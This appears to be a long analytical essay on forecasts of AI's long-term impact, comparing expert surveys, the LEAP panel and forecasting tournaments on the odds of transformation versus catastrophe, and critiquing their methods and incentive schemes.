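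Extinction is a far more extreme example of a bad outcome than "rapid growth in human flourishing" is of a good one. AI Impacts could have matched them by replacing extinction with a rapid decline in flourishing, which people could survive and reverse, or by replacing rapid growth with something like Ord's near-perfect future, lasting for millions of years. Either change would probably have lowered the ratio of good to bad, by making the bad category easier to reach or the good one harder.

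Nobody knows how large the effect would be. Some respondents may have paid more attention to the word "extremely" than to the examples. The answers are still good evidence that researchers give substantial probability to both very good and very bad futures, but the exact 2-to-1 ratio depends partly on where the team set the boundaries between outcome categories.

### Objections to the survey and Grace's replies

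Much of the criticism concerns how people reported the 2023 results. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim leaves out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and treats "extremely bad" as meaning only extinction.

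To find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts also asked several versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% or 10%, so in 2023 AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. Grace is more cautious in the 2025 *FAQ*. She accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and reports some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters. The 5% is therefore better read as an estimate for something closer to existential catastrophe. Literal extinction would have a lower probability, which would make the ratio of good outcomes to extinction higher.

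#### Whether worried people were more likely to answer

The response rate was 15%, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Grace replies that the rate is normal for so large a survey and that few respondents had a strong interest in the subject, since only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among respondents who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability given to extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5%.

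This is a good reply to the claim that a group of activists produced the result, but it does not rule out a milder bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A difference of nine percentage points between people who take a survey about the future of AI and people who ignore it seems quite possible.

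A median near zero is much less plausible. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance. More than half of the non-respondents would have to hold that view for the median of everyone invited to be zero.

Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of people who did and didn't respond. People in industry, women and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part. Most of these characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers, although women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Experience may matter a little, since 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

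The paper's appendix gives conflicting figures on whether thinking more about the subject makes people more worried. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, which would put their median above 10%. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. At least one table must be wrong if both describe the same people.

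Grace has a more convincing answer to a related worry, that unconcerned people left when they saw questions about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% if the least worried 5% had left early and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the direct question about extinction. About 15% of the people who opened the survey answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

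#### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean "extremely unlikely", perhaps one in a million, but Grace finds this hard to believe. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many people also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they too had meant tiny probabilities.

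Others note that the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. A better reason to trust the results is that the team registered its analysis in advance and released the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can check the results whatever anyone's motives were.

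AI researchers may be poor forecasters of this kind of event. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the survey a "very large survey full of contradictions". In the clearest example, two similar questions about machines outperforming people produced dates almost 70 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting general AI, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match what happens.

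Grace accepts most of this. She thinks the forecasts are rough and unreliable, and that individual researchers must often be wrong because they disagree so much. But she defends the survey for two reasons. First, it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which some people had used to reassure the public. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks many fairly well-informed guesses are better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

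Her first point depends only on the answers being honest, and the survey supports it well. The second depends on the answers being at least somewhat accurate. Averaging can cancel out individual errors but not an error that most respondents share, such as overconfidence that their field will turn out well. A forecaster can reasonably use the survey as a starting point for *q* while allowing that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

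### How dated the 2023 answers are

Respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Three years later, the AI Futures Project considers a similar milestone several times as likely by the same date. The survey's dates now look outdated, although the two groups are very different.

The answers about good and bad outcomes may be less outdated, because respondents gave them assuming that HLMI exists. Learning that it will come sooner would change them only if arriving early makes it more or less dangerous. Researchers have also seen much more of how advanced AI systems behave, which could change their answers in either direction.

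AI researchers seem to be growing more concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, while 38% chose a faster one. The two questions are different, though, and a researcher could come to favour slowing down because HLMI seems closer, without thinking it any more likely to end badly.

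## Expert panels and public polls on the scale of change

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys judge how the future will turn out if high-level machine intelligence exists. Their answers are less informative about how much change to expect by a given year, and a shift between surveys may only reflect who answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) helps with both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed this panel about once a month since June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

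### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) included 339 experts in its first three survey waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also describes two comparison groups, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls.

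Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. Among those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as how interesting someone finds the subject.

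The experts disagree a great deal, but economists and AI company employees give similar forecasts as groups. About half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How large an effect by 2040

LEAP's broadest question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver introduced in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels are rarer. Panellists divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 of the ten-level scale according to AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040.

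The panel answered this question in its first wave in 2025 and again in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table gives the average answers from Wave 8, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
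| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 5 to 7 | Anything from windscreen wipers to social media | 30% | 34.5% |

Levels 9 and 10 together come close to what forecasters usually mean by a transformation, since the examples for level 9 include agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. On that reading, experts put the probability of an AI-driven transformation by 2040 at about 35%, and superforecasters put it at about 32%. Their probabilities for a transformation in the usual sense may be somewhat lower, because Silver also puts the printing press at level 9, and it arguably changed daily life less than farming did.

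The members of the public on the panel expect less change than the experts do. In the 2025 wave, they gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 22%, compared with 32% from the experts.

Average forecasts rose over the nine months between the two waves. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level went from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. If we take the logarithmic scale literally, the experts' rise means an impact about 1.6 times as large, and the superforecasters' about 2.5 times. Individual changes were mixed, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by that much.

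Much of the increase came from people moving away from the lower levels. The share of returning experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Across all experts, the probability of level 8 or above, meaning that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, rose from 63% to 70%. The probability of level 9 or above, meaning that it will matter at least as much as farming, rose only from 32% to 35%.

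The institute will never score this question because it considers the answer inherently subjective. It gave prizes for thoughtful explanations instead, so panellists had less reason to be careful with their numbers than on questions with a checkable answer.

#### A high level can be a disaster

The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether the impact is good. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Silver's definitions of the levels. Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and says that AI taking humanity's dominant position would be a 10. The 11% that experts give to level 10 may therefore include both a flourishing posthuman civilisation and human extinction.

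LEAP's phrase "net impact" adds some doubt, because one panellist might take it to mean the overall size of the change, while another might subtract the harms from the benefits and give a lower level to a world with a lot of both.

The experts' answers give level 10 a probability of only 11%, but if each level really has ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 accounts for about 80% of the average impact their answers imply. Whether AI turns out well or badly then depends mostly on how level 10 divides between good and bad outcomes. According to Zvi, Silver's chart splits it evenly, while Zvi thinks the odds are against humanity. If half of level 10 is bad and all of level 9 is good, the experts' answers give 29.5% to a good transformation by 2040 and 5.5% to a bad one, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If three-quarters of level 10 is bad, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The panellists did not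 give these splits, so the ratios show only how sensitive the result is to the split assumed.

In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said AI would have a "somewhat" or "very" positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

People can expect a good result overall while expecting particular things to get worse. For example, 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, although 72.7% thought it would make them better at solving problems. Imagining the Digital Future (2024) surveyed a different group of experts, and more than half expected AI's effects by 2040 to be more negative than positive for each of privacy, wealth inequality, elections, warfare, human rights and civility.

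### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best human minds, compresses years of research into days, weeks or months, and can write a novel good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. The moderate scenario lies in between.

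Experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and expects the panel to split 60 to 40 between them. She answers 40% for rapid. A second forecaster sees a 40% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 60% chance of unmistakably moderate progress. If he gives the average share he expects, he gives the same answer with very different beliefs. If he gives the most likely share, he answers 0%, because the panel will probably be unanimous for moderate.

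Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed its wording. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, had defended the original presentation, arguing that the figures could still represent the probability that a scenario best matches reality, and that asking people to predict the panel's verdict let the institute reward good forecasts on a matter with no objective measure.

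The point about rewards is sound, but a predicted share equals a probability only if panellists expect almost everyone to agree. That seems unlikely when each scenario combines programming, novels, robots and scientific research.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes substantial progress, leaving no option for stagnation. The author replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario, and that the Richter question covers a wider range. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also disputes how the institute summarises its results, saying that a blog post about Wave 5 left out important nuance from the full report, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI.

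Wave 8 handled a similar problem better. Experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel either will or won't agree, so the answer is a genuine probability. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the economically useful, non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median estimate was 80%. If the panel does agree before 2100, the median estimate was a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% and 40%.

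The 20% is well below the 35% that experts give to levels 9 and 10 by 2040. Some experts may think AI could rival the Industrial Revolution without being so generally capable. Part of the gap could also be statistical, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

### The same panel on catastrophe and on benefits

In mid-2026, LEAP devoted one wave to the risks of AI and the next to its benefits. Both asked what would follow if the slow or rapid scenario came true. The vote-share error does not affect these answers, because they do not depend on how likely each scenario is.

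The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses much the same threshold for catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities of one due to AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' unconditional forecasts are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

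Rapid progress thus multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI would be the largest single source of that risk but far from the only one.

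The 35% for levels 9 and 10 and the 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 do not show that experts consider transformation 17 times as likely as catastrophe. The 35% is an average and the 2% is a median, and the 2% leaves out bad outcomes that kill fewer people, such as permanent tyranny. The 35% also includes at least some of the catastrophes, since someone who expects AI to kill a tenth of humanity would surely put it at level 9 or 10.

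Experts expect large benefits from AI, but not posthuman ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, about 2.5 million in 2023, would fall to 1.65 million by 2050 in the slow scenario and 500,000 in the rapid one. With rapid progress, growth in advanced economies would rise from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%.

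At 5% growth an economy doubles every 14 years, and at 10% every 7. Either rate would be remarkable for a rich country, but Hanson's next growth mode would double the world economy every week or two. A life expectancy of 95 is also far below the 500 years on Bostrom's list. The answers are a little strange given the premise, because if machines could do years of research in weeks by 2030, one might expect more than ten extra years of life seven decades later. Some forecasters gave reasons for expecting limits, such as poverty and weak health systems. Others may not have thought through the scenario's consequences.

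Forecasters also did not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none was above 6.1 in any scenario. Some respondents pointed out that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Others expected the wealth to be shared unevenly or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

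### Forecasts that events overtook

Several of LEAP's questions about AI capabilities already have at least a partial answer. In LEAP's *Wave 2*, which ran in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%.

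A little over a year later, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's question will take longer to settle formally, because the Clay Mathematics Institute must first report a solution, and most of a panel of five specialists must agree that AI's contribution was original and important and that the solution was unlikely to have been possible without it.

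How quickly the problem was solved is evidence about the experts' forecasts, though a solution alone would not show that a 60% forecast was wrong. If the median expert's 60% assumed a constant hazard rate, it implied about a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026. The same assumption gives about 12% for an expert at 81% and about 3% for one at 30%. Most experts presumably expected the hazard to start low and grow as AI improved, which would make these figures smaller. So the result should have surprised even the most optimistic quarter of the panel.

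Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is 5 correct answers out of 15, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

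These errors are a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario than the panel did in 2025. For someone who otherwise accepts the panel's judgement, this makes both extremes more likely, raising the expected gains in health and wealth and moving the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from near 2% towards 10%. The errors are much weaker evidence about the panel's forecasts of social effects, because solving a mathematical problem does not require anyone to change how they live.

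### What would follow from automated AI research

In 2025, METR ran a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how AI capabilities might lead to social change. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered what would happen if AI took over AI research.

They first estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If developers use twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same result, effective compute quadruples.

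The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which added far fewer percentage points to the superforecasters' much lower estimates.

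The written explanations suggest why the two groups' forecasts differed. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such extreme results either way.

METR warns that the sample was tiny and unrepresentative, and that participants sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the pattern suggests that faster AI progress alone may not lead people to agree on how likely transformation or catastrophe is. Two people could agree on every capability forecast and still differ by a factor of more than 30 in their estimates of how AI would affect the world.

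The chosen events also include both good and bad outcomes. Energy use might double because of an economic boom or halve because of a collapse. METR wanted signs of both extreme growth and extreme instability, so the pilot is better evidence of how much continuity forecasters expect than of how they weigh the two extremes.

### What the public expects

LEAP's public sample expects AI to have less effect than the experts expect, including less harm. In Wave 9, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public was also less likely to expect a positive effect overall, so expecting less of AI does not seem to make people hopeful about it.

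This sample may be more hopeful than the public as a whole. It consists largely of people who had already taken part in demanding research projects, although the institute weights their answers to match the American population. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans a similar question about the next 20 years, and 17% expected a positive effect, compared with 42% in LEAP. The results for experts were almost identical, at 56% in the Pew survey and 57.5% in LEAP. The gap between the two public figures could come from differences in the samples, differences in the answer options, or a change of opinion between the polls.

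In an older survey, *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley (2015) asked roughly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia directly about collapse and extinction, without mentioning AI. Of the respondents, 54% put the risk of "our way of life ending" within a century at 50% or higher, and 24% put the risk of humans being wiped out that high.

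If 24% of people give extinction at least a 50% chance, the average across everyone must be at least 12%, even if all the others say zero. Likewise, the average for the end of our way of life must be at least 27%. Neither figure fits entirely on one side of the comparison between transformation and catastrophe. Industrialisation ended a way of life for most of the people it reached, and their descendants are mostly glad of it, so a respondent who expected a wonderful transformation could reasonably have given a high chance to the end of our way of life too. In the survey, 78% also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, but that measures what people want rather than what they expect.

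The extinction figure is clearer but harder to take at face value. Members of the public give far smaller probabilities of extinction when they answer in odds instead of percentages, so a minimum average of 12% may depend heavily on the response format.

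## Forecasting tournaments on extinction and advanced AI

A forecasting tournament gives people more reason to take care than a survey usually does, because the organisers compare each forecast with what happens and pay those who come closest. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster can expect her best score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that rain has an 80% chance, her expected score is 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 100%.

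### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

This kind of scoring does not work for forecasts about 2100. Few of today's forecasters will be alive to collect a prize, and a prize that distant is unlikely to make them think harder now. Extinction forecasts are even harder to reward, because an organiser can pay forecasters only if humanity survives, in which case the best forecast was 0%. A forecaster who cares only about the money should therefore answer 0%, even if she thinks humanity will probably go extinct.

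Impatience can also lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, imagine a best-of-three contest in which Alice has already beaten Bob once. If the two are evenly matched, Alice has a 75% chance of winning, made up of a 50% chance that she wins the next match and a 25% chance that she loses it and wins the last. Suppose the organiser pays forecasters as soon as the contest ends, and one forecaster values money after the second match one and a half times as much as money after the third. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula, that forecaster does best by reporting 80%. Only a win for Alice can end the contest early, so an impatient forecaster cares more about her score in the futures where Alice wins. In data from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that real forecasters respond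 to this incentive.

A question about whether AGI will exist by 2100 is similar, since it can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline. Ordinary scoring therefore encourages forecasters to overstate the chance of AGI and understate the chance of extinction. Both errors make transformation look more likely relative to extinction.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters as soon as all their forecasts are in, without waiting for the outcome. Organisers split forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the forecasters expect one another to try to be accurate, the best way to predict the other group's median is to try to be accurate too.

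Forecasters rewarded for matching each other may also settle on an answer that takes little effort. In the team's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to write 0, none of them gains by doing any work. The problem goes away if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, because they can then win only by doing it too.

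Even with conscientious forecasters, the method rewards agreement. Someone who privately puts extinction at 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, scores best by writing 1% and by ignoring any good evidence she thinks the other group has not seen. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss very little evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a large group does not help when everyone in it shares a mistaken assumption.

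The team tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people from an online research panel, who forecast end-of-month figures such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes under ordinary scoring. A second group competed for the same prizes under reciprocal scoring, by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the prizes went to people at random. The typical participant was about equally accurate in the first two groups and less accurate in the third. On another measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

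The method does seem to make people try. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because skilled forecasters' answers were already fairly close to the truth with less than four weeks to go, while nobody knows how close their consensus about the next century is.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute reverses these two numbers, but its table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI.

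Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, joined teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons after discussion. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030, they used a version of reciprocal scoring in which each participant gave her own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only these predictions counted towards the score. The published medians come from the participants' own forecasts, which for these later dates were neither penalised for being unusual nor directly rewarded for being accurate.

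The table combines these medians with figures from Hadshar's companion post on when advanced AI will arrive. The numbers in brackets show how many people answered, where the posts include that number.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% (88) | 12% (30) |
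| AI causes extinction | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 75% (about 30) | 85% (12 to 15) |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% (at least 34) | 19% (at least 10) |

The expert figures for AI risk come from AI specialists, while those in the last two rows come from experts in all the tournament's subjects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the probabilities of extinction from AI, but these figures are for extinction from all causes.

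Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.1%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. By these estimates, a larger share of catastrophes would be irreversible if AI were the main danger.

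Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. Among the top fifth, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 0.09% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This group included only 16 superforecasters and five experts, which is a reason not to trust its figures more than the others. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, which could explain this advantage even if they are no better at judging extinction risk.

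### Transformation and extinction in the same group

These figures allow a comparison of transformation and catastrophe within roughly one population, but the answer depends heavily on which rows are compared. Superforecasters considered AGI 75 times as likely as extinction by 2100, but growth above 15% less than three times as likely as extinction. For experts, AGI was about 14 times as likely as extinction, and growth above 15% about three times as likely. If "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity, superforecasters considered it more than three times as likely as growth above 15%, and experts considered the two about equally likely.

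The experts gave both explosive growth and extinction this century six or seven times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the ratio between the two events was almost the same in both groups.

The arrival of AGI would not by itself transform how people live, because AGI is defined by what machines can do. A company could announce one as late as 2099, governments could restrict it, or it could be too expensive for most uses. Superforecasters evidently took possibilities like these seriously. If explosive growth requires AGI, their medians imply only about a 4% chance of it given AGI, while the experts' medians imply about 22%.

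However, growth above 15% is too strict a test for a change as deep as industrialisation. At that rate the world economy doubles every five years, and growth during the Industrial Revolution never came close to it. People could also live far longer, or hand most decisions over to machines, without such growth. The probability of a change that deep should therefore lie between the two rows.

A survey that the organisers ran after the tournament comes closer to the usual meaning of transformation. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly in some other way. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Those chances are 13 times the tournament's figure for extinction by 2100 among superforecasters, and about 4 times the figure among experts. Extending the AGI forecasts to 2100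 could only raise these ratios. The samples are also larger, with 78 superforecasters and 59 experts, but nobody was paid for accuracy.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. The same survey asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as growth above 15%, and separately for the probability of such growth by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, but the median AI expert gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, and the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% and 3%. Forecasters seem to have reacted to the words "transformative AI" as well as to the definition. Since the experts' median changed threefold between two versions of nearly the same question, ratios like 3 to 1 and 13 to 1 are very rough.

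The organisers also asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070:

| | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row differ from the earlier medians because they cover only people who completed the later survey. The last row is the closest thing in the tournament to an estimate of *q*, the share of transformations that end in catastrophe. It leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse, so *q* would be somewhat higher.

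Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by AI when they assumed AGI. But the question she quotes from the later survey is about human extinction and doesn't name a cause. If the superforecasters took it literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their estimate, because their median for extinction from any cause was already 1%.

### Four months of argument with little effect

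According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuading others.

We would expect people who are mainly trying to get the answer right to converge, because each has some reason to move towards the conclusion of someone equally careful and well informed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when they could not soon be embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants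 also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That explanation could apply to both sides, since a sceptic who gives a very low figure for 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment. Evidence about the worried participants' short-range forecasts does not show which group's long-range forecasts were biased.

Several participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complex questions in comment threads and wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Commenters also put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which left far fewer experts to persuade the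 others.

About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If poor discussion was the main obstacle to agreement, better discussion should have helped. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The concerned group's estimates therefore reflect the views of worried experts, and are much higher than the median for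 AI experts in the tournament.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, talked online and on video calls, and searched for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

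From start to end, the median estimate of this risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The sceptics may have contributed little even to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

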